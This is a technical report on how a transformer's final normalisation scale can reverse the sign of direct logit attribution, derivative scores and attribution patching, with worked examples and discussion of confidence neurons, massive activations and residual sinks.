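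One objection is that removal is artificial, since no ordinary input makes a trained model run with one head's output deleted. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can produce internal states that are impossible on any input, and they suggest either avoiding zero ablation or freezing LayerNorm while ablating. With the final scale s frozen, removing c lowers the logit by D, so the exact direct effect equals D. On this view, the reversed sign is a side effect of an unnatural experiment, and D better describes what the head does.

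But freezing the scale gives the unembedding a vector it never receives in normal use. Before the gain, RMSNorm always produces a vector with a root mean square of 1, apart from the effect of the tiny constant under the root. In the example, dividing x − c by the old s gives a root mean square of 0.95. Both experiments are unnatural, but recomputing s at least normalises the vector as the model does.

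Freezing the LayerNorm scales is more useful as a control. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) recorded the scales of an intact GPT-2 small and reused them after removing the heads that copy a name to the output. Backup heads contribute more when those heads are missing, and they kept about 81% of that increase with the scales frozen. Changing scales therefore explain some of the increase but not most of it.

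A stronger defence of D doesn't involve an experiment at all. D values divide the logit of a single run into shares, which is why Bruijns and colleagues hold the scale fixed. Exact direct effects don't add up to the logit, as the three-dimensional model shows:

| Component | D | s'/s | Exact direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −0.5 | 0.88 | −0.83 |
| Head | +0.5 | 0.47 | −1.18 |
| MLP layer | +2 | 0.79 | +2.00 |
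| Sum | 2 | | −0.02 |

The logit is 2, but the exact direct effects sum to almost zero. Each effect comes from a separate experiment in which the other two components are present, so the effects need not sum to the logit and cannot be used as shares of it.

The weakness of the accounting view is that a component's share of the value may have little to do with what the value depends on. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about video classifiers that also have a residual stream and a final normalisation. Contributions measured along the classifier's own row of weights sum exactly to the logit. But a contribution that only stretches the stream gets credit, and the paper concludes that it should get none because the logit would be the same without it.

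That conclusion does not hold in general. Suppose two components each write exactly half of x. Each has a D of L/2, but removing either leaves the direction of the stream, and hence the logit, unchanged. Both exact direct effects are therefore zero. This correctly describes the removal of one component, but it credits neither with any of the logit, although together they produce all of it.

Trędowicz and colleagues avoid part of this problem by crediting each block of layers with the change in the normalised logit when the block adds its output. These credits account for the changing scale and still sum to the total change, but they depend on the order in which we add the outputs. In the three-dimensional model, the head's credit is +1.84 if we add it straight after the embedding, and −1.18 if we add it after both the embedding and the MLP layer. Blocks have a natural order because the model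 runs them one after another, but it runs the heads within a layer in parallel, so any order among them is arbitrary.

The right quantity therefore depends on the claim. D is the right evidence that a head's output accounts for +0.5 of a logit of 12, or that the head writes towards the token. It does not establish that the head raises the logit, as Bruijns and colleagues conclude. Their conclusion is about what would happen without the head, and it holds only where D exceeds the threshold. The exact direct effect supports that conclusion if all other outputs stay the same. Claiming that the whole model would give the token a lower logit without the head requires the total effect.

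Pruning is one case where the effect of removal matters directly, because an engineer who deletes an expert to save memory will run the model without it. Li and Xu compared pruning by their score with deleting the least-used experts. After removing half the experts from OLMoE, which has 64 per layer, they measured a perplexity of 32.48 with their score and 49.14 with the usage count (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). This result supports measuring the change after normalisation, although the two rankings differ in more than their treatment of the scale. Calculating the change with all other outputs fixed is still only a guide, because the pruned model sends tokens to the surviving experts, which changes those outputs.

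## What the normalisation Jacobian does to the sign

Instead of removing a component, a researcher can strengthen or weaken its output by a tiny fraction and record which way the logit moves. Many interpretability tools rely on such small changes because a single backward pass can compute the effects of all of them. The effect on the logit depends on the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives) of the final normalisation.

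### Deriving the Jacobian

The token direction u already contains the gain and the centring, so the only step left to differentiate is the division of x by s. Suppose x changes by a small vector δ, and s changes by Δs as a result. To first order,

change in x/s ≈ δ/s − (Δs/s)(x/s)

The first term is the change at the old scale, and the second comes from the new scale. Since s is proportional to the length of x, and only the part of δ along x changes that length to first order, Δs/s is (x·δ)/|x|². Substituting this gives

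change in x/s ≈ (1/s)(I − x̂x̂ᵀ) δ

where I is the identity matrix and x̂ is x divided by its own length. The matrix x̂x̂ᵀ picks out the part of a vector that lies along x. The Jacobian therefore deletes that part of the change and divides the rest by s. The deleted part has no effect because stretching x without turning it leaves the normalised vector as it was.

Dividing by s makes the derivative small where the residual-stream vector has a large norm. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, prove a bound of this kind and use it to explain massive activations, a few residual-stream entries far larger than the rest. Only the deletion, not the division by s, can change a sign.

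The deletion also matters in training. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*, trained networks that normalised as usual but treated the mean and standard deviation as constants when computing gradients. These networks did worse than ordinary ones on six of eight datasets, and one translation model failed to train. With the full Jacobian, the gradient passed back through the final normalisation has no part along x, so it never directly pushes a component to lengthen the stream.

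### The sign condition

Strengthening a component by a small fraction ε means setting δ = εc. The logit then changes by ε times

u·c/s − (x·c/|x|²)(u·x/s) = D − ρL

where ρ = (x·c)/|x|² is the alignment share, the fraction of the stream's length along its own direction that the component supplies. D − ρL is the derivative score. It has the opposite sign to D if and only if D lies between 0 and ρL.

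When the logit and D are both positive, the derivative score is negative if the component supplies a smaller share of the logit than of the stream. The head from the earlier example has a D of +0.5 for a token with a logit of 12. If its output is parallel to x and supplies 5% of the stream, its derivative score is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

Equivalently, in terms of angles, the sign flips when cos(u,c) lies between 0 and cos(u,x)·cos(x,c). The lengths of all three vectors cancel, so for given directions, a small component and a large one get derivative scores with the same sign, whereas the effect of removing a component also depends on its size. With LayerNorm, the three vectors are centred, so their cosines are ordinary correlation coefficients. The derivative score then has the sign of the partial correlation between u and c, controlling for x.

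For a pair of tokens, D and L are differences between the two tokens, as before, and the correction is zero when their logits are equal. For a single token's log-probability, L is the token's logit minus the probability-weighted mean logit, which is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the token.

### Scores that sum to zero

The components add up to x, so their dot products with x add up to |x|² and their alignment shares add up to 1. The D values add up to L, so the derivative scores of all components add up to L − L = 0. This makes sense because strengthening every component by 1% makes x 1% longer without changing the logit.

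The three-dimensional model from earlier, with L = 2, shows both totals:

| Component | ρ | D | ρL | D − ρL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.15 | −0.5 | 0.30 | −0.80 |
| Head | 0.56 | +0.5 | 1.11 | −0.61 |
| MLP layer | 0.30 | +2 | 0.59 | +1.41 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this result that includes the small constant e under the root. Their result applies to "gradient × input", an explanation method that multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Behind a LayerNorm, these scores sum to only e/(e + v) of the output's score, where v is the variance of the vector. For the model above, with e = 10⁻⁶, the sum is about a ten-millionth of the logit. They call this loss "relevance collapse".

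The derivative scores sum to zero, so some are negative unless all are zero. This holds for every token in every model with such a normalisation, so a negative derivative score is weak evidence of suppression. Suppose two perpendicular components of equal length make up the whole stream and supply 3 and 7 of a logit of 10. Each has an alignment share of one half, so their derivative scores are −2 and +2. The first component's score is negative because it supplies a smaller share of the logit than of the stream. It still writes towards the token, and removing it would lower the logit from 10 to 9.9.

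### When the derivative and removal disagree

In that example, removal and the derivative give opposite signs. A larger component makes the reason easier to see. Let c be 0.8 times as long as x and perpendicular to the sum of the other components, which is then 0.6 times as long as x. Let L = 10 and D = +5.

Without the component, the model divides the remaining 5 by a scale 0.6 times as large. This gives a logit of 8.3 and an exact direct effect of about +1.7. The alignment share is 0.8² = 0.64, so the derivative score is 5 − 6.4 = −1.4. Varying the component's strength from zero upwards shows how both can be right:

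| Strength of the component | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 8.33 | 9.88 | 10.40 | 10.31 | 10.00 | 9.65 |

The logit peaks when the component is at about 56% of its normal strength, so weakening the component slightly from full strength raises the logit. Removing it altogether lowers the logit.

The removal test compares D with (1 − s'/s)L, while the derivative test compares it with ρL. The fraction 1 − s'/s is never larger than ρ, because x − c is at least as long as its projection onto x, which is (1 − ρ)x. So for a token with a positive logit, a positive derivative score guarantees a positive exact direct effect, but a negative score leaves the sign of that effect undetermined. If the logit is negative, only a negative derivative score gives a guarantee, which is that the exact direct effect is also negative.

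The thresholds coincide when c is parallel to x and shorter than it. They move apart as more of c lies at right angles to x. When c is perpendicular to the sum of the other components, they stay apart even for small components, as these values for L = 10 show:

| Length of c relative to x | Removal threshold | Derivative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

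For such components, switching from D to the derivative score therefore helps little in finding the sign of the removal effect. In the first row, D has the wrong sign between 0 and 0.05, and the derivative score does between 0.05 and 0.10.

### A large change in real models

In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) apply the derivative formula to changes that a whole prompt causes. They ask why a model that knows an answer gives a wrong one after the prompt asserts something false. Their δ is the difference between the residual streams with and without the false claim. They call the D term "semantic alignment" and the −ρL term "norm correction". They show that the terms cancel when δ is a multiple of x, so shrinking the stream cannot by itself lower the logit of the right answer.

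Zhang and Lin tested three models on 300 questions from two standard knowledge benchmarks, and kept only cases where the false claim turned a right answer into a wrong one. The claim made the residual stream about 2% longer in Llama-3.1-8B, about 1% shorter in Qwen-3-4B and about 6% shorter in GLM-4-9B. The average cosine between δ and the right answer's unembedding row was −0.060 in Llama, −0.115 in Qwen and −0.146 in GLM. Zhang and Lin conclude that the claim turns the stream sideways to the right answer's direction instead of pushing against it.

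Their logits don't fit that conclusion well, because the right answer's logit often fell from strongly positive to near zero or below. A change exactly perpendicular to u leaves u·x unchanged, so it can rescale a positive logit but can't make it negative. For the logit to become negative, the semantic alignment term must more than cancel L, even if the cosine is small. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so even −0.060 is a clear push against the token.

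The norm correction is also nonzero even when the stream's length doesn't change. If δ is half as long as x and leaves the stream's length unchanged, ρ is −0.125. For a logit of 10, the derivative formula then adds 1.25, although the scale hasn't changed. Zhang and Lin noticed a related failure of the first-order formula. When x points directly at the right answer, a perpendicular δ has no effect to first order, although it lengthens the stream and so lowers the logit. For that case they used the exact lengths.

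### Freezing the scale on purpose

The ordinary Jacobian of the normalisation maps x to zero, so it can't be used to reconstruct the model's output. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) wanted a matrix that reproduces the model's output for one input when multiplied by that input. Golden therefore detached the scale s, treating it as a constant during differentiation. This leaves the forward pass unchanged, but the derivative of x/s becomes I/s, and multiplying that by x gives exactly x/s.

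Golden did the same with the attention weights and with the nonlinear factor in each MLP activation. The resulting "detached Jacobian" reproduced the output vectors of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic, while the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce them.

At the final normalisation, multiplying a component by the derivative of the logit gives exactly D with the detached Jacobian, which treats the scale as a constant, and D − ρL with the full Jacobian. Ali and colleagues had already proposed detaching the scale and the attention weights so that explanation scores would add up to the model's output. In their tests, which added or deleted parts of the input in order of score, their method beat the existing ones on most tasks. These results support the order of the input scores but don't directly test the sign of any one score.

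Accurate reconstruction is not evidence about signs either. It shows that contributions add up to the output across the whole network, just as the D values add up to L. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian holds only at the input where it was computed, but the effect of changing a component depends on how the network behaves around that input.

### Whether the projection changes rankings

LOCOS, a method for finding retrieval heads, replaces the whole Jacobian with the identity. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* argues that the final rescaling leaves the ranking of heads unchanged. This is true of s, but not of the gain, nor of the projection, which subtracts a different ρL from each head.

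Suppose L = 10 and two heads have D values of +0.6 and +0.5, with alignment shares of 0.04 and 0.01. Their derivative scores are +0.2 and +0.4, so their order reverses. If the first head's alignment share were 0.07, its score would be −0.1 and its sign would change too.

The identity can be a poor approximation to the projection for logit attribution, even though the projection deletes only one direction out of thousands. The logit depends on one particular direction, and the deleted direction is that of x, the sum of the components. The alignment shares of n components therefore average 1/n, whereas those of random vectors would average zero. For some other purposes the deletion is negligible. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) studied how many independent directions survive as gradients pass back through untrained networks, and found that the projections in the normalisation layers remove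 almost none.

LOCOS is partly protected because it subtracts the average contribution a head makes when reading text outside the needle. The correction for this contrast is L times the difference between two alignment shares. It is small if the head's output aligns equally well with the stream wherever the head reads from.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* also checks the approximation with a tuned lens, a learned linear map for each layer from the residual stream to a prediction. In Gemma-3-27B, the high scores stayed in the same band of late layers. The tuned lens is a poor test of the projection, because x̂ differs at every position and a fixed map can at most remove the direction that the residual streams share on average.

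### Attribution patching

Activation patching runs a model on two prompts and copies one component's output from one run into the other. This is slow in a large model because each component requires a separate run, so researchers often approximate it with derivatives. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced this approximation, which multiplies the change in each component's output by the derivative of the result with respect to that output. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component. If a component affects the logits only through the final normalisation, the estimate is the derivative formula with δ equal to the new output minus the old one.

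The projection does most damage when someone replaces the whole residual stream. Suppose that the old stream x just before the final normalisation gives a logit L at scale s, that the new stream gives L' at scale s', and that θ is the angle between them. Then

true change = L' − L

derivative estimate = (s'/s)(L' − L cos θ)

estimate with s held fixed = (s'/s)L' − L

With L = 3, L' = 2, equal lengths and an angle of 60 degrees, the true change is −1. The fixed-scale estimate is also −1, but the derivative estimate is +0.5, which has the wrong sign. Holding s fixed is therefore the better approximation when a replacement turns the stream without changing its length much, as may well happen with two similar prompts.

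*RelP* (2025) changes attribution patching in this way, holding every normalisation scale constant in the backward pass to avoid the collapse that Ali and colleagues described. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the modified method to score components in its study of circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. At the final normalisation, the modified score is D of the new output minus D of the old one, so it has the same sign errors as D when the replacement changes the length.

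Baroni and colleagues tested how much of attribution patching's error comes from normalisation. They compared GPT-2 small, their LayerNorm-free version of it, and a control they had fine-tuned with LayerNorm. On 480 indirect object identification prompts, they patched the residual stream before each transformer block and compared attribution patching's estimates with the results of actual activation patching. Removing LayerNorm did not improve the estimates, contrary to their expectation. Averaged over layers, the LayerNorm-free model's improvement on the control was −0.026 on a normalised logit-difference scale, with a standard deviation of 0.082. They suspect that the error comes from the model's other nonlinear parts.

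This result is little evidence about the final normalisation on its own, because a change to the stream before most blocks passes through several attention and MLP layers before the output, and errors from those layers may be much larger than any from the normalisation. The test also measured the size of the errors, not how often the sign was wrong. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) treats GPT-2 on this task as a case where attribution patching of individual components should already be accurate, and predicts much larger errors in Pythia-410M. The comparison would be worth repeating in a model like Pythia-410M.

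*When Attribution Patching Lies* traces the errors to the second-order term, which describes how the derivative changes as the activation changes, and proposes correcting for it. This correction may not fix a wrong sign at the final normalisation. In the example with L = 10 and D = +5, adding the second-order term changes the component's estimated effect from −1.4 to −1.1, but the true effect of removal is +1.7.

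### Models that normalise each sublayer's output

Most current transformers normalise the input of each sublayer (attention or MLP) and add the sublayer's output to the residual stream unchanged. OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 normalise the output before adding it, which Everett calls Output-Norm. Gemma 3 also normalises the input of each sublayer, but OLMo 2 does not.

If m is the sublayer's raw output, r its root mean square and g' the gain of this extra normalisation, the sublayer adds

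c = g' ⊙ m / r

to the stream. For a whole sublayer nothing else changes, as long as D uses c and not m. Using m by mistake omits g', and unequal gains can reverse the sign just as they can at the final normalisation. The LOCOS formula has no term for this step, although Gemma 3 normalises its attention outputs too.

A single head or neuron inside the sublayer now passes through two normalisations. Let mᵢ be its raw output, and let cᵢ = g' ⊙ mᵢ / r be its part of c. The D values of these parts still add up to the D of the sublayer. But strengthening mᵢ also increases r, which weakens everything else in the sublayer. The derivative score becomes

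(Dᵢ − ρᵢL) − ρ'ᵢ(D − ρL)

where D and ρ belong to the whole sublayer, Dᵢ and ρᵢ belong to cᵢ, and ρ'ᵢ = (m·mᵢ)/|m|² is the part's alignment share within the sublayer. The shares ρ'ᵢ add up to 1, so the scores of the heads or neurons now sum to zero within every sublayer, even if the sublayer as a whole strongly promotes the token.

For example, when two tokens are tied, L = 0 and the final normalisation needs no correction. Suppose a sublayer scores +2 for one token against the other, and one of its heads contributes +0.1 of that, with an alignment share of 0.2 inside the sublayer. The head's derivative score is then 0.1 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.3. Without the extra normalisation, the tie would have guaranteed the sign of D.

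The extra normalisation can also inflate derivative estimates. Patil, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)*, measured the raw MLP outputs in the last five layers of OLMo-2-7B. The average root mean square r rose from 0.9 to 2.7 across these layers, but r was only about 0.1 at some positions. Dividing by such a small r amplified their gradients by up to 12 times, notably at the beginning-of-text token, and they had to impose a minimum r of 0.5 to keep training stable.

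Attribution patching has the same problem at these positions. Suppose the raw output has a root mean square of 0.1, and a patch replaces it with a perpendicular one with a root mean square of 1. Ignoring the gain, the derivative predicts a change in the normalised output with a root mean square of 10. The true figure is about 1.4, because the model rescales both outputs to the same length.

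## Components with very large outputs

D has the wrong sign when it lies between 0 and (1 − s'/s)L. If removing a component barely changes the scale, its D can have the wrong sign only when it is close to zero. The change in scale depends mainly on the length of the component's output relative to that of the whole residual stream.

### Relative length

Let q = |c|/|x| be a component's relative length. If its output is perpendicular to the sum of all the others, Pythagoras' theorem gives |x|² = |c|² + |x − c|², and therefore

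s'/s = √(1 − q²)

The threshold is then (1 − √(1 − q²))L, which is roughly q²L/2 for short outputs. Doubling the length of an output doubles D but about quadruples the threshold.

| q | s'/s | Threshold when L = 10 | Smallest safe cos(u,c), as a share of cos(u,x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 0.46 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 50% |

The last column gives the same threshold in terms of angles. When q = 0.1, a positive D has the right sign as long as the component's cosine with the token direction is at least a twentieth of the residual stream's. When q = 0.8, it has to be at least half.

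Most components have outputs short enough that the sign of D is fairly safe to trust. If the stream were the sum of 100 perpendicular outputs of equal length, each would have q = 0.1. For a logit of 10, the average D would be 0.1 and the threshold would be 0.05, so only components with a positive D below 0.05 would have the wrong sign.

A large component mainly puts its own sign at risk. It can also affect the signs of small components, because it largely determines the direction of x. Take a small component with q = 0.05, in a stream whose cosine with the large component's output is 0.8:

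| Direction of the small output | s'/s | Threshold when L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to the rest of the stream | 0.999 | +0.01 |
| Along the large output | 0.960 | +0.40 |
| Against the large output | 1.040 | −0.40 |

In the first row, the large component makes the small one's sign more reliable because it lengthens the stream, which lowers q for everything else. If the large output barely affects the logits itself, D and L both shrink in proportion to 1/s, while the threshold shrinks much faster. This reasoning does not apply to small outputs that point along or against the large one, since even a short write in that direction noticeably changes the stream's length.

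### Confidence neurons

A large component with a large D is usually safe too. With q = 0.8 and L = 10, a D of +6 clears the threshold of 4 easily. The trouble comes from long outputs in directions to which the unembedding hardly responds. In the limiting case D is zero for every token, and the exact direct effect is

L − L' = −(s/s' − 1)L

Removing the component would multiply every gap between two logits by s/s' without changing the ranking of the tokens. The component therefore acts like a softmax temperature of s/s', which is 1.25 when q = 0.6. At that temperature, removing the component would increase a lead of 3 logits to 3.75, and the odds from about 20:1 to about 43:1.

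Direct logit attribution gives such a component a score near zero, and the sign of that score is weak evidence of the component's effect. For example, if a neuron with q = 0.3 scores +0.02 for a token that leads its rival by 5 logits, removing the neuron increases that lead by 0.22.

Neurons of this kind exist in the last MLP layer of several models. Researchers call them entropy neurons or confidence neurons, and Stolfo, Wu and colleagues explained how they work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). In GPT-2 Small, they looked for neurons with long output vectors whose dot products with the unembedding rows vary little across tokens. Such neurons barely affect the probabilities directly. They then fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss over 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the final LayerNorm scale recomputed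 and once with it frozen.

The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six confidence neurons. In some cases, the change at a frozen scale was only a small fraction of the full change. Stolfo and colleagues call the full change the total effect and the change at a frozen scale the direct effect. Only the final normalisation comes after the last MLP layer, so their total effect corresponds to the exact direct effect in this report, measured against the neuron's mean. Their direct effect, like D, leaves out the change in s.

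This experiment recorded absolute changes in loss, so it shows how much of the effect passes through the scale but not in which direction. A closer look at one of the strongest, neuron 2378 in the last layer, supplies the direction. The neuron slightly raised the loss where the model was already right, and it prevented large losses where the model was confidently wrong. The formula predicts this pattern, because a longer stream costs the right token some of its lead when it is ahead and helps it catch up when it is behind. The effect can be large in particular contexts. GPT-2 becomes very confident when a passage of 100 tokens appears a second time, and there, capping this single neuron at its earlier average lowered the entropy of the prediction by up to 70%. (Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens.)

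A long vector can have so little direct effect because GPT-2 Small's unembedding shrinks about a dozen of its 768 input directions almost to zero. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space, and the confidence neurons write almost entirely within it. They found similar neurons in LLaMA2 7B, Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

*Context Copying Modulation* later found that confidence neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than the model's other neurons, so large weights are not a reliable way to find them. Weight size alone doesn't determine q, because the length of a neuron's output also depends on how active the neuron is.

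*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) selects neurons by how evenly they affect the logits and how much of their output lies in the null space.

The null space is only approximate, so writing to it also has some direct effect on the logits. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) holds the final scale fixed, which rules out any temperature effect, and still finds that the directions the unembedding amplifies least matter more than their size suggests. This may be because the usual measure of amplification counts every vocabulary token equally, so a direction can look negligible and still separate the few likely tokens. A component that writes in these directions may therefore have small D values that matter, in addition to its effect on the scale.

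Models without LayerNorm allow a cleaner test of the mechanism. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three top confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium, their LayerNorm-free version of it, and a fine-tuned control. Fixing all three at their averages lowered the original model's entropy by over 3% but changed its loss by only 0.1%. The effect was similar but weaker in the control. In the LayerNorm-free model, fixing the neurons changed neither entropy nor loss, although they still had long output vectors and wrote mostly to the null space. This is strong evidence that the neurons affect entropy through the LayerNorm scale.

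Baroni and colleagues report an exception in GPT-2 XL, where the same ablation shifted the model's confidence in the opposite direction. The formula allows for this, because a neuron that partly cancels what other components have written to the null space reduces the residual stream's norm and so makes the model more confident. Baroni and colleagues did not test whether this explains the result.

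### Massive activations

Some MLP layers near the start of a model write far longer vectors than any confidence neuron. These layers produce massive activations, which *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines as residual-stream entries with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. If the other 4,095 entries at that position all had the median magnitude, they would form a vector of length about 13.

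Massive activations always appear in the same few dimensions of a given model. The positions depend on the model:

| Where massive activations appear | Models |
|---|---|
| Starting token only | GPT-2, LLaMA2-13B, MPT |
| Starting token and the first full stop or newline | LLaMA2-7B |
| Starting token, punctuation and some words such as "and" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

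Several papers from 2026 explain how massive activations arise. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them to one or two early blocks. The source is typically an MLP layer whose output grows with the square of its input's alignment with one direction, called the trigger direction here. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns it towards the trigger direction. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first.

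*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found a single layer responsible in Qwen3-4B. After that layer, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the input. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the trigger to one entry of the MLP layer's input. These accounts are compatible if the trigger direction lies mostly along that entry.

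The model depends on massive activations but not on their exact values. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, its predictions collapsed, but setting them to their averages left performance almost unchanged. After normalisation, a token with massive activations has a nearly constant vector, and many attention heads attend heavily to that token, a pattern known as an attention sink.

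Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations and attention sinks occur together because of the pre-norm design, which normalises only each sublayer's input. To test this, they trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. Normalising each sublayer's output as well reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while attention sinks remained almost as common and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. The extra normalisation does not always prevent massive activations. Gemma-2-2B has it, but *the curious case of the bos token*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that they still form on the first token.

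The largest entry doesn't always account for most of the vector's length. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) removed the largest entry in one experiment, and the token's root mean square changed by only about 5%. This means that the entry was about 0.31 times as large as the vector's full length. Several large entries together determine the scale there, so looking only at the largest can understate the problem.

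### Residual sinks

Massive activations affect few positions. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder kind of outlier called a residual sink, a fixed dimension whose value is persistently larger than those of other dimensions at nearly every token. The paper reports residual sinks in Qwen3-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS has no massive activations on real tokens, so residual sinks can occur without them.

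Qiu and colleagues propose that both kinds serve "outlier-driven rescaling". A large entry raises s, which shrinks all the other entries. If the outlier supplies a fraction r of the stream's length, the others keep only √(1 − r²) of the normalised length, the same expression as for a perpendicular component. The gain then nearly removes the outlier, so a residual sink, like a confidence neuron, has little direct influence and acts mainly by changing the scale. In one of their models, the gain in the sink dimension fell as low as 0.004, while most other gains were close to 1.

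Two-billion-parameter models were trained with a cap on residual-stream entries to test whether models need this rescaling. A cap of 100 made training diverge, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. Capping may disturb training in other ways, so more informative evidence comes from adding a learned gate after each normalisation, which lets the model rescale its activations directly. The gate reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss by 0.006. Outliers seem to be one way for the model to get a useful rescaling, and it relies on them less when it has another.

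It is less clear how much models need rescaling. Qiu and colleagues replaced normalisation with a function that acts on each entry separately, and the loss rose by 0.259, equivalent to about 30% higher perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues made a similar replacement in their larger model and found that performance did not suffer, with a perplexity of 10.0 against 10.1.

Residual sinks can affect whether D has the right sign because many components can write to the same dimension, at positions where researchers do read predictions. Suppose the sink supplies 0.8 of the stream's length, and a head adds 5% of the stream's length in that dimension. If the final gain there is close to zero, this write adds almost nothing to D, but it raises the threshold D must exceed to about 0.4 for a logit of 10. If the rest of the head's output gives it a D of +0.3, removing the head raises the logit to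 about 10.1, so D has the wrong sign. This problem does not arise for a head that writes nothing to the sink dimension. Qiu and colleagues averaged their activations over all layers, so their results do not establish how large residual sinks are at the final normalisation, which determines the size of this error.

One of their remedies would also hide the problem from an analyst who looked only at the residual stream. It multiplies each dimension by a learned number before the normalisation, so the weights can create the outlier. The largest residual-stream activation falls to 640, but the normalisation scale still depends on large values that appear after the multiplication. In such a model, the analyst has to calculate q from the multiplied vectors.

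### What reaches the final normalisation

Most of the massive activations have disappeared by the time the residual stream reaches the final normalisation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or more late blocks cancel them by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign. If attention and MLP layers are counted as separate blocks, this happens in block 62 of 64 in Llama 2 7B and in the last block of Llama 3 8B.

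Suppose an early MLP layer writes a vector 50 times as long as x, and a late one cancels it. The stream returns to an ordinary length, but both writes are still terms in the sum, each much longer than x. Removing only the early write leaves the late one uncancelled, so s'/s is about 50. If L = 10 and the early layer's D is −5, the logit after removal is 15/50 = 0.3, and the exact direct effect is +9.7, opposite in sign to D. Removing either write alone flattens all the logits, so each layer appears to support whichever token is ahead, almost regardless of its D. Treating the two layers as a single component avoids this problem, because their combined output has an ordinary length.

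This happens only at positions with massive activations, which in GPT-2 are mainly at the first token. Baroni and colleagues measured the norm of the residual stream at that token in GPT-2 Medium. With LayerNorm, the norm jumped from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, and first-token norms were typically close to ten times those at other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500 in every layer. Their training procedure encouraged uniform norms, but they saw the jump disappear even without that encouragement. The first token's unusually large norm therefore seems to depend on normalisation, as the rescaling account predicts.

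*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) reports that the LayerNorm scale in GPT-2 varies little between forward passes except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens, where it tends to be much larger. Leaving out these positions should therefore avoid most of the risk from massive activations in GPT-2. Few studies read predictions at the first token anyway, since the model has only one token of context there.

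Models that also form massive activations on punctuation and common words need more care. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in texts of 4,096 tokens, the affected words and punctuation were mostly near the beginning, but interpretability prompts are often only a sentence long, so all their tokens are near the beginning. For instance, the prompt "Angela Merkel is the leader of" ends in "of", which can carry massive activations in Mixtral, and the model predicts the answer at that position. The first token may not be affected in every model. McClendon and colleagues found that the position of the massive activations varied between training runs with different random seeds, so they located it in each model by looking for the largest activations.

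## How large the normalisation error is in real models

The threshold that D must exceed depends on how much removing a component changes the scale, which has to be measured. Two studies have compared D with the effect of removing attention heads in a way that isolates the final normalisation. Both used small, older models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. Researchers have measured normalisation effects in models with billions of parameters, but for other interventions.

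### The average error in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, after filtering out sequences with unusual tokens. For every attention head, they computed D and the exact direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They summarised the difference with the normalised mean absolute error:

error = mean of |D − exact direct effect| / mean of |exact direct effect|

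| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 0% | 0% to 0% |

In the original model, D differs from the exact direct effect by about half the effect's average size. The zero in the last row follows from the constant scale, so it mainly confirms that the code is correct. In the control (second row), 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning do not reduce the error. There is also little evidence that they increase it, because the first two intervals overlap heavily.

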